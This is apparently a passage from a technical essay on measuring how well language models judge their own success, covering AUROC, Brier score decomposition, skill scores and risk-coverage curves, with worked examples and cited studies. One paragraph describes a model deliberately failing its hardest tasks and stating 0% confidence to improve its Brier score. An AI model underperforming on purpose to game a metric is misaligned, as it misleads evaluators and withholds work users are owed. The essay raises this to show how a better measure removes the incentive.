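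Each model's confidence matches its true success rate in each of the three groups, so both have an ECE of zero. The AUROCs differ because the weaker model's chance of success ranges from near certain to near zero across tasks, while the stronger model has a good chance on every task. The stronger model's few failures are mostly due to chance, on tasks where fairly high confidence was justified.

A short derivation shows what AUROC measures in such cases. Take two tasks with success rates *p* and *q*, where *p* is higher. The chance of solving the likelier task and failing the other is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the opposite result is *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between these is *p* − *q*. Averaging over all pairs of tasks gives, for a model that states its exact success rates,

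AUROC = ½ + *D* / (4*a*(1 − *a*))

where *a* is accuracy and *D* is the average difference in success rate between two tasks picked at random. (The two picks can come from the same group.) For the weaker model, *D* is 40 points and the denominator is 1. For the stronger one, *D* is only 8.4 points and the denominator is 0.32. The smaller denominator partly makes up for the smaller differences, but not fully.

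The same formula works for Models S and L, because recalibrating them would make their confidence match their success rates without changing AUROC. *D* is 20 points for Model S and 2 for Model L. Model L's AUROC of 0.56 could have different explanations. Each of the 800 tasks in its high-confidence group may have had a 91.25% chance of success, in which case no confidence score could have better predicted which ones it would solve. Or Model L may have been bound to solve 730 of them and fail the other 70, and its confidence didn't separate the two sets. A single attempt at each task can't distinguish these possibilities, but running every task many times would.

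This limit applies to advance predictions. For confidence in finished answers, the best possible AUROC is 1, whatever the mix of tasks.

AUROC can also rise without better self-assessment, when a new model stops making the confident mistakes that lowered its predecessor's score. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) found rises both with and without better self-assessment. Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and from 0.565 to 0.771 between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli then examined how each newer model handled the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

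| Older and newer model | Questions | Newer model right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |

Gemma 4 got most of these questions right. It was hardly less confident about the ones it still got wrong, and its mean confidence was 91 on 32 questions that it newly got wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer, but its confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81. Cacioli describes the Gemma result as error removal and the Opus 4.5 result as a gain in monitoring.

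Some fall in confidence was likely anyway, because the older model had been unusually confident on these questions and extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again. But selecting questions the same way produced almost no fall in the other two comparisons, so this effect probably explains little of the change in Opus 4.5.

### Knowing the task and knowing the attempt

An agent, a model that works through a task over many steps, can be good at telling hard tasks from easy ones but unable to tell whether its current attempt is going well. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. It reports 90% confidence in every attempt at the easy task and 10% in every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 over the attempts at either task alone.

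Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these abilities. The agents play ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, and at every step they state their confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara computes AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one.
- Between-task AUROC does the same after replacing each step's confidence with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count.
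- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that have both.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC also requires the two steps to have the same step number.

The results below are for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, before any training on confidence.

| | 7B agent | 14B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 20.1% | 36.9% |
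| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.456 |
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.698 |
| Step number alone, pooled, all steps | 0.817 | 0.755 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.616 |

Early on, both agents are good at predicting which tasks they will fail, but much worse at predicting which attempts will fail. Between-task AUROC can exceed the pooled value because averaging removes the noise in individual steps.

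The "step number alone" row uses a rule that ranks early steps above late ones without using any information from the agent. This rule has a higher AUROC than either agent's confidence. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so most late steps belong to failures, and an agent whose confidence simply fell over time would get a respectable pooled AUROC. In the first three steps, the rule is no better than chance.

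Whether the larger agent has better self-assessment depends on which steps are included and whether AUROC is pooled or computed within tasks. On pooled AUROC, the larger agent is slightly ahead in the first three steps, though well within the margin of error, and behind over all steps. Its within-task AUROC in the first three steps is 15 points lower than the smaller agent's and, if anything, below chance. The within-task figures come from only 20 tasks for the smaller agent and 22 for the larger, with 95% intervals of 0.515 to 0.696 and 0.395 to 0.519 respectively.

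Hathidara then trained the 7B agent with a reward for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. Four versions of the reward raised pooled AUROC in the first three steps by 0.048 to 0.101. A control that rewarded only the correct format raised it by 0.019, which could be chance. Within-task AUROC showed no detectable improvement on ALFWorld, and all four estimates of the change were slightly negative. After training, the agent's confidence was a better early predictor of which tasks it would fail. At the first step, before the game had given the agent feedback on any action, pooled AUROC was 0.64 to 0.70, up from 0.56.

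Calibration error over all steps fell much more, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The exception was a second game, TextWorld, where within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. But a comparison with the format-only control couldn't establish that the confidence reward caused the rise.

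Other evidence suggests that much of what looks like self-knowledge is a sense of which questions are hard for everyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question, yes or no. For seven pairings of a model and a benchmark, they also asked that model 20 times and used its share of yes answers as its confidence. In six of the seven, the average answer across all the models predicted the model's success better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.62 using its own confidence and 0.75 using the consensus. The consensus had an advantage, because pooling answers from different models cancels out individual quirks that remain when one model is asked repeatedly. Still, if a model had much private knowledge of its own abilities, its own confidence ought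 to have been the better predictor more often.

Pooling can make correlations misleading in the same way. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about very well-known entities and half about very obscure ones, along with documents that contradicted the true answers. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across all the questions, confidence correlated at 0.305 with how well known the entity was, measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the obscure entities alone, the correlation was −0.005. The ratings tended to be 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones, with no finer distinctions.

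The correlation was bound to shrink somewhat, since page views vary less within one half than across both, but it vanished. Among the obscure entities, confidence still correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the particular fact before seeing the document.

### Few failures, wide margins

The more accurate a model is, the fewer failures there are to compare with its successes, and the less precise its AUROC becomes. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate formula for the standard error:

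SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the true AUROC, n₁ is the number of successes and n₀ is the number of failures. Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both outrank one random failure, which is approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random success outranks two random failures, which is approximately 2A²/(1 + A).

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.70 and the benchmark has 1,000 tasks. At 50% accuracy, with 500 successes and 500 failures, the standard error is 0.016 and the 95% interval is about ±0.03. At 95% accuracy, with only 50 failures, the interval is about ±0.06. (The formula treats the two groups slightly differently, and swapping their roles gives ±0.08.) Narrowing the interval back to ±0.03 at that accuracy would take nearly 4,000 tasks.

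Models S and L have only two confidence levels, so the sampling error of their AUROCs can be calculated directly from the shares of successes and failures at the higher level. It is about 0.03 for Model S and 0.05 for Model L. The gap of 0.15 between them is too large to attribute to chance. Many published differences between models are smaller than 0.15.

Splitting a benchmark by subject makes the problem worse. Cacioli divided the MMLU questions into six subject areas, giving 198 combinations of model and area. The median combination had 20 errors and a 95% interval 0.20 wide. One of the more striking results, an AUROC of 0.82 for the model GLM-5 in the humanities, was based on three errors.

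Cacioli also reran GLM-5 three months later with the same prompt and settings. The model was right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of the 598 questions common to both runs, yet its overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Readers could easily mistake a change of that size between two generations of a model for progress.

### Ties and round numbers

Language models asked for a probability, much like people, tend to say 80% or 90% rather than 83%. When a correct and an incorrect answer have equal confidence, the pair counts as half in the AUROC, so a model that uses few distinct values might score closer to 0.5 than it would on a finer scale.

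In the three-group example, suppose the stronger model rounded its 99% and 95% to the same number. Its AUROC would drop from 0.77 to 0.74, although only its reported confidence would have changed. If it gave 90% for all three groups, its AUROC would be 0.5. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which changing the confidence scale changed how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, including in leading models such as GPT-5.2. The survey also notes that there is little systematic study of such choices. A newer model may therefore have a higher AUROC just because it uses more of the scale.

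AUROC also depends on how ties are handled. Ties make up 42% of Model S's pairs and 62% of Model L's. If a researcher left them out instead of counting each as half, the AUROC would be 0.86 for Model S and 0.65 for Model L. These figures would describe only the pairs whose scores differ, and AUROCs from studies that handle ties differently are not comparable.

The software that extracts confidence from a model's replies can also create ties, because it needs a rule for replies that contain no number and often fills in 50%. In the first version of the *Atlas*, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.53, which Cacioli interpreted as a distinct kind of failure, but 980 of its 1,500 confidence values were the software's default. On the 518 usable replies in which the model did state its confidence, AUROC was 0.80. The near-chance result was therefore an artefact, though 0.80 may not be the right figure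 for the model either, because those replies weren't a random sample of the questions.

Filling in missing confidence scores can also exaggerate the benefits of training. In a separate experiment on recorded ALFWorld games, Hathidara reports that training raised pooled AUROC from 0.517 to 0.681. The untrained model often omitted its confidence, and the software filled in 0.5. On the steps where the untrained model did give a number, its AUROC was 0.610. More than half of the apparent gain could therefore come from the model learning to state its confidence in the required format.

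### Grading errors count for more as failures become rare

The discussion so far has assumed that every answer is graded correctly. In practice, answer keys can contain mistakes, as on Humanity's Last Exam, and automatic graders sometimes misjudge answers. Suppose a grader flips 3% of marks at random, regardless of the model's confidence. If the model answers 10,000 questions with 95% accuracy, the grader marks 285 of the 9,500 right answers as wrong and 15 of the 500 wrong answers as right. Of the 770 recorded failures, 37% are actually correct answers.

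Let *s* be the share of recorded successes that are real, and *t* the share of recorded failures that are real. A pair made up of one recorded success and one recorded failure can arise in three ways:

- Both marks are correct, with probability *st*. The real success then outranks the real failure with probability A, the true AUROC.
- Both marks are wrong, with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*). The pair is back to front, and the probability is 1 − A.
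- One mark is wrong. Both answers are then really right or both are really wrong, and the recorded success ranks higher half the time.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = ½ + (A − ½)(*s* + *t* − 1)

At 50% accuracy, *s* and *t* are both 0.97, so a true AUROC of 0.85 is observed as 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.94 = 0.83. At 95% accuracy, *s* is 0.998 but *t* is 0.63, so the same true AUROC is observed as 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.628 = 0.72. The table shows how the gap between true and observed AUROC grows with accuracy for a set of 10,000 answers.

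| Accuracy | Real failures marked wrong | Successes marked wrong | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 150 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 1,940 | 240 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 970 | 270 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 485 | 285 | 0.72 |
| 98% | 194 | 294 | 0.64 |

A series of models with equally good discrimination would thus seem to get steadily worse at it as they became more accurate. More data wouldn't fix this, because it is a bias rather than sampling error.

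*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*, where *p* is the share of flipped marks. Its derivation assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The formula agrees with the first row of the table but would also give 0.83 for every other row.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive the same kind of expansion as the one above in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, and conclude that random grading errors shrink AUROC towards 0.5 but don't, on average, change the ranking of methods for measuring confidence. This is right when the methods are scored on the same answers, because *s* and *t* are then the same for all of them. The conclusion doesn't extend to comparisons between two models with different accuracy, for which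 *s* and *t* differ even if the grader is equally reliable on both.

### When the grader and the confidence score share a bias

Grading errors can also raise AUROC if they correlate with the model's confidence. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length causes this in practice. A common confidence score multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower scores. Some common graders also penalize length. ROUGE-L F1, for example, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. References are often only a word or two, so a correct answer in a full sentence can fall below the passing mark. Long answers then get both low confidence and low marks, so the confidence score appears to detect errors even when some of those answers are correct.

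Suppose, for example, that a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. Its confidence is high for every short answer and low for every long one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The grader marks the short answers correctly but marks every long answer wrong. All 50 answers marked right now have high confidence, but only 50 of the 150 marked wrong do, so the observed AUROC is 0.83.

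Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, using four models and four sets of questions. Changing the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length, used alone as a confidence score, did about as well as serious methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under graders that use a language model to judge correctness.

To check which graders were reliable, the researchers had four people mark each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks. Most of the word-overlap and similarity graders agreed poorly, partly because their results depended heavily on the score required to pass.

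This finding is mainly about comparing confidence methods, but it matters for comparing models too. If a newer model writes longer answers than its predecessor, or varies their length more, a grader with a length bias will distort the two models' AUROCs by different amounts, and the distortion could go in either direction.

Researchers can also make a favoured method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that perplexity, a confidence score based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of their tests when they averaged over several language-model judges. That rose to 44.4% when they picked the most favourable grader each time.

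They recommend averaging AUROC over several judges and prompts. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Where possible, they prefer tasks with an exact check, such as code that must pass a set of tests.

Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model supplies the confidence scores and judges the answers, its errors in the two roles are likely to be correlated. A model that is confident in a false answer may well mark it as correct, so the mistake is counted as a confident success and the model's AUROC rises.

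## The Brier score and the part of it that is only accuracy

Calibration error favours Model L and AUROC favours Model S, so a score that responds to both calibration and discrimination might seem able to settle the matter. The usual candidate is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

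Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence on task *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a solved task adds 0.01 to the sum and a failed one adds 0.81. Model S scores 0.210 and Model L scores 0.0905, so on this measure Model L looks more than twice as good.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task and states a confidence of *q*. Its expected score on that task is

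*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first part depends on what the model states, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule.

Many plausible alternatives to the Brier score don't reward honest confidence. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better, a model with a 70% chance of success would average 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. The ECE doesn't reward false certainty in this way, but as the always-70% model showed, it doesn't reward information either.

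The second part, *p*(1 − *p*), remains even if the model's stated confidence exactly matches its chance of success, *p*. It is largest when that chance is 50% and close to zero when success is nearly certain. Weather forecasts can also score well because the outcome is easy to predict. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of a forecast with high quality but little value.

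### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to separate this part from the rest. Group the tasks by confidence, and let w_k be the share of tasks at confidence level c_k, q_k the share of those that the model solves, and *a* its overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k (c_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

- The first sum is the calibration term. Like the ECE, it measures the gap between confidence and success rate at each level, but it squares the gaps.
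- The second sum is resolution. It measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread out around the overall accuracy. Greater resolution lowers the score, hence the minus sign.
- The last term depends on nothing but accuracy. Forecasters call it uncertainty, but "accuracy term" is clearer here.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra in two steps. Within one confidence level, the expected score is (c_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k), for the same reason as in the single-task case. The average of q_k(1 − q_k) over all levels is *a*(1 − *a*) minus the variance of the success rates, and that variance is the resolution. It is also the variance that a model's confidence would still have after perfect recalibration.

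| | Calibration term | Resolution | Accuracy term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Model L | 0.001125 | 0.000625 | 0.090 | 0.0905 |

Model L's Brier score is lower by 0.1195. Solving more tasks would alone have lowered it by more than that, 0.150, and better calibration by a further 0.009, but lower resolution raised it by 0.039. Model L's resolution is almost zero because its success rates at its two confidence levels are so close together.

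Resolution, unlike AUROC, doesn't depend on whether higher predictions go with positives or with negatives. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that predicts 0 for every positive and 1 for every negative. Its resolution is as high as possible, and the whole penalty is in the calibration term, which is 1. Its AUROC would be 0.

The decomposition is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Bins that cover a range of confidence leave a small remainder, which was between 0.003 and 0.006 for stated confidence in one set of results described below. Bins with few answers also inflate the calibration term and resolution by chance, but by nearly the same amount, so the two errors largely cancel in the total.

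### Low accuracy also lowers the score

The accuracy term peaks at 0.25 when a model is right half the time. Above 50%, it shrinks as accuracy rises, to 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%. Below 50%, it grows as accuracy rises, so improving on a hard benchmark can worsen a model's Brier score.

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) trained models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether their own solutions were right. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 8.6% of the problems and had a Brier score of 0.097. Qwen3-8B solved 49.8% and had a Brier score of 0.206, more than twice as bad. Yet Qwen3-8B was far better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.57. If the Llama model had stated 8.6% confidence for every problem, its Brier score would have been about 0.078, better than its actual score.

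The same thing happens when one model answers two sets of questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe to estimate from Qwen3-14B's internal activations whether the model's answer would be right. The probe's Brier score was slightly better on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, than on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

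| | Accuracy | Calibration term | Resolution | Accuracy term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

On TriviaQA, the probe's Brier score was less than half that of a constant forecast. On SimpleQA, the probe did worse than a constant forecast, but its score was still low because the model failed so often. Xi and colleagues warn against comparing the accuracy term across models or question sets.

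### The Brier skill score

A common correction is to compare the score with that of a constant forecast. A model that always states its own accuracy has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*). The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement on this:

Skill score = 1 − Brier score / (*a*(1 − *a*)) = (resolution − calibration term) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no better than always stating the average success rate. Model S has a skill score of 0.125 and Model L about −0.006, so the ranking has reversed. Model L would have done marginally better by stating 90% for every task.

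The correction matters more for self-assessment than for ordinary forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the skill score to language models that forecast questions from prediction markets. Those models all forecast the same events, so they share a base rate and the skill score ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. When models predict their own success, their base rates can differ, so the two scores can rank them differently.

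They do differ in the benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. *ConfidenceBench* reports that the larger model of a generation consistently had the lower Brier score, and concludes that scale predicts calibration quality. Its published accuracies are enough to calculate the skill scores.

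| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy term | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |

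Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score is largely due to being right more often. In skill, GPT-5's advantage over the much smaller Nano disappears, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, though neither gap is large enough to count as a real reversal. Refusals may also have helped Nano's score, because it refused 18.7% of the questions and the researchers scored refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence.

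But much of the pattern remains. Each Claude Opus model still beats the Sonnet model of its generation, and the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 is far too large for accuracy to explain.

The benchmark's reference point is a Brier score of 0.1875, which a model gets by guessing among four options and stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse. But 0.1875 is the accuracy term of a model that is right a quarter of the time, so it is a poor baseline for one that is right much more often. Claude Opus 4.1 scores worse than 0.1875 despite having positive skill, while a model with 80% accuracy could beat that score just by stating 80% every time.

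### Accuracy still affects the skill score

The skill score does not completely remove the effect of accuracy, so two models with equally good knowledge of their own abilities can get different scores. In the three-group example from the discussion of AUROC, both models state their exact success rates, but the weaker model's skill score is 0.135/0.25 = 0.54 and the stronger model's is 0.0067/0.079 = 0.08.

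The stronger model's success rates are 99%, 95% and 80%, which leaves little variation to predict. Dividing by the accuracy term allows for the fact that outcomes vary less when accuracy is high, but the success rates have bunched together even more. This puts a ceiling on the skill score. If a model has at least an *m* chance of solving every task, the variance of its success rates can't exceed (1 − *a*)(*a* − *m*), so for advance predictions

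maximum skill score = 1 − *m*/*a*

For the stronger model, *m* is 0.80 and *a* is 0.913, so the ceiling is 0.12 even with perfect self-knowledge. The weaker model's ceiling is 0.90. Like the limit on AUROC, this ceiling doesn't apply to confidence in finished answers.

A change in accuracy can also change the skill score while AUROC stays the same. Suppose later versions of Model S, like the 660-task version described earlier, solve more tasks but report confidence in the same way, so AUROC stays at 0.71.

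| Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score | Skill score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 66% | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.156 |
| 90% | 0.120 | −0.333 | 0.067 |

The skill score rises at first because higher accuracy reduces the model's overconfidence. By 90% accuracy the model is underconfident, and its skill score is well below zero. Recalibration removes the penalty for underconfidence, but the skill score still falls as accuracy rises. The Brier score improves with each row of the table.

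### What the parts reveal in 12 models

Few studies of language models publish the parts of the Brier score separately. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) does so for 12 models on 38 tasks, divided into standard and hard sets. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other aspects of the task, such as how much effort it took and how pleasant it was. The researchers rescaled each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities. Rescaling affects the calibration term much more than resolution, because it keeps the ratings in the same order.

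They leave out the accuracy term because they wanted to compare the seven ratings from each model, and the term is the same for all seven. To compare models, we have to put it back. They report the accuracy needed to do this for six of the models on hard tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration term | Resolution | Accuracy term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
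| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.200 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.236 | 0.312 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.237 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.249 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 0.248 | 0.011 | 0.195 | 0.432 |

Qwen3 30B has a better Brier score than DeepSeek V3.2 because it solves fewer tasks. Its calibration is no better, and its resolution is about half as high. DeepSeek V3.2 has the better skill score, at −0.32 against −0.49.

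Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 mini have very different total Brier scores but almost the same resolution. Most of the difference in their totals comes from overconfidence. GPT-5.2 mini's mean confidence was 37 points above its accuracy, and the square of that gap, 0.138, makes up nearly all of its calibration term.

The separate terms of the Brier score show the effect of scale more clearly than the total would. Between the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 Instruct, the calibration term on standard tasks fell from 0.167 to 0.029, while resolution went from 0.000 to 0.001. The larger model's confidence was much closer to its success rate on average but still nearly useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Here too, the calibration term is almost exactly the square of the overconfidence gap, which fell from 41 points to 17. That gap narrows whenever an overconfident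 model solves more tasks, so removing the accuracy term doesn't remove all the influence of accuracy.

A rating that has little to do with success can still have a low Brier score. For Gemini 3 Flash on hard tasks, ratings of pleasantness have a Brier score of 0.28, better than the 0.35 for confidence, but a resolution of only 0.003. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that pleasantness ratings were usually near the middle of the scale, which keeps the calibration term small. Ratings of effort, with the scale reversed, had higher resolution than confidence in all 12 models on the hard tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash, effort had a resolution of 0.052 and a Brier score of 0.21.

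### When the raw score is the right one

The accuracy term doesn't affect a comparison of confidence signals when the answers stay the same. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, it was 0.202 for every signal. Agreement among repeated answers had a better Brier score than stated confidence (0.147 against 0.171) because its resolution was 0.032 higher, which outweighed a calibration term that was 0.006 worse.

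The raw score is also the right measure of the total loss from relying on a model's forecasts. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. The loss is *t* for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − *t* for rejecting a right one, which makes *t* the best threshold for that user. If the model states a confidence of *c*, the average loss across users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is *c*²/2 for a wrong answer and (1 − *c*)²/2 for a right one, which is half the Brier score in both cases. Users of Model L therefore lose less on average than users of Model S, mostly because Model L gives them fewer wrong answers to accept.

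Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about image classifiers that can reject uncertain predictions in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Such a system can prevent undetected failures by making fewer errors or by catching the ones it makes, so they argue that an evaluation of the whole system should count both. But they don't recommend the Brier score for this, because it also counts calibration, which is irrelevant when only the ranking of answers matters.

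Cost is not the same as usefulness, though. A model that fails every task and always states 0% has a perfect Brier score of zero, because its forecasts never mislead anyone. To compare the usefulness of two models, we have to count the right answers as well. If accepting a right answer earns 1 − *t* and accepting a wrong one loses *t*, the average benefit over the same users is

(accuracy − Brier score) / 2

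This gives 0.195 for Model S, 0.405 for Model L and zero for the model that always fails.

Counting right answers also removes the advantage of failing on purpose. The Brier score discourages dishonest forecasts only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome, and a model that predicts its own success can influence it. If the stronger model in the three-group example deliberately failed every task in its hardest group and stated 0% for them, its Brier score would improve from 0.072 to 0.019 and its skill score from 0.08 to 0.92, but its average benefit to users would fall from 0.42 to 0.31.

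## Selective prediction and abstention scores

That benefit calculation assumed that users reject answers one at a time. A model can also reject tasks itself through selective prediction, answering only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstaining. Researchers measure how well this works by coverage (the share of tasks the model answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

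### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a model answers more of the tasks. To draw one, researchers take three steps:

1. Sort the tasks by confidence, highest first.
2. Let the model answer only the top fraction, and record the error rate among those answers.
3. Repeat this for every fraction up to 100%, and plot the error rate against coverage.

As with AUROC, only the order of the confidence values matters. Tasks with equal confidence have no order, so the figures below are averages over all possible orders of those tasks.

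| Coverage | Model S error rate | Model L error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 8.75% |
| 80% | 35% | 8.75% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose Model S and Model L are each given 1,000 questions. If Model S answers only the 500 it is most confident about, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and it skips 200 questions it would have gotten right and 300 it would have gotten wrong. If Model L answers only the 800 it is most confident about, its accuracy rises only from 90% to 91.25%, and it skips 170 questions it would have gotten right and 30 it would have gotten wrong.

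Model L still has a lower error rate than Model S at every coverage. Its highest error rate, 10%, is half of Model S's lowest. A user who can tolerate errors in 10% of answers could therefore let Model L answer every question, but could not use Model S at any coverage. This advantage comes almost entirely from Model L making fewer errors overall, since abstaining when its confidence is low removes very few of them.

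### Four summaries of the same curves

The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate over all coverages:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

Here r(c) is the error rate at coverage c. Lower is better for every measure in this group. Model S's error rate is 0.2 up to half coverage and 0.6 − 0.2/c beyond it, so its AURC is 0.261. Model L's AURC is 0.089.

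Accuracy has a large effect on AURC. If confidence is random, the error rate is the same at every coverage, so AURC is simply 1 − *a*, where *a* is accuracy. Even perfect confidence doesn't bring AURC to zero, because a model that has used up its right answers has to add wrong ones to reach full coverage. The best possible value is

1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*

which is 0.094 for Model S and 0.005 for Model L. Model L's actual AURC is therefore better than Model S's would be with perfect confidence.

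Excess AURC subtracts this best possible value to try to isolate the quality of the ranking. It is 0.168 for Model S and 0.084 for Model L, so Model L still appears better. However, the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. A model with random confidence has an excess AURC of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.306 at 60% accuracy and 0.095 at 90%. A model that is right 90% of the time and has random confidence therefore scores better than Model S, even though Model S's confidence is informative.

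Dividing excess AURC by the difference in AURC between random and perfect confidence at the same accuracy gives a score of 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. Model S scores 0.55 and Model L 0.88, so the ranking reverses.

Traub and colleagues propose a fourth measure, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It counts the wrong answers as a share of all tasks, including those the model declined. At 50% coverage, for example, Model S gives 100 wrong answers to 500 tasks, which is a selective risk of 20% but a generalized risk of only 10%. AUGRC is the average of this generalized risk over all coverages, and it depends on accuracy and AUROC alone:

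AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

| Measure | Model S | Model L | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.261 | 0.089 | L |
| Excess AURC | 0.168 | 0.084 | L |
| Excess AURC, rescaled | 0.55 | 0.88 | S |
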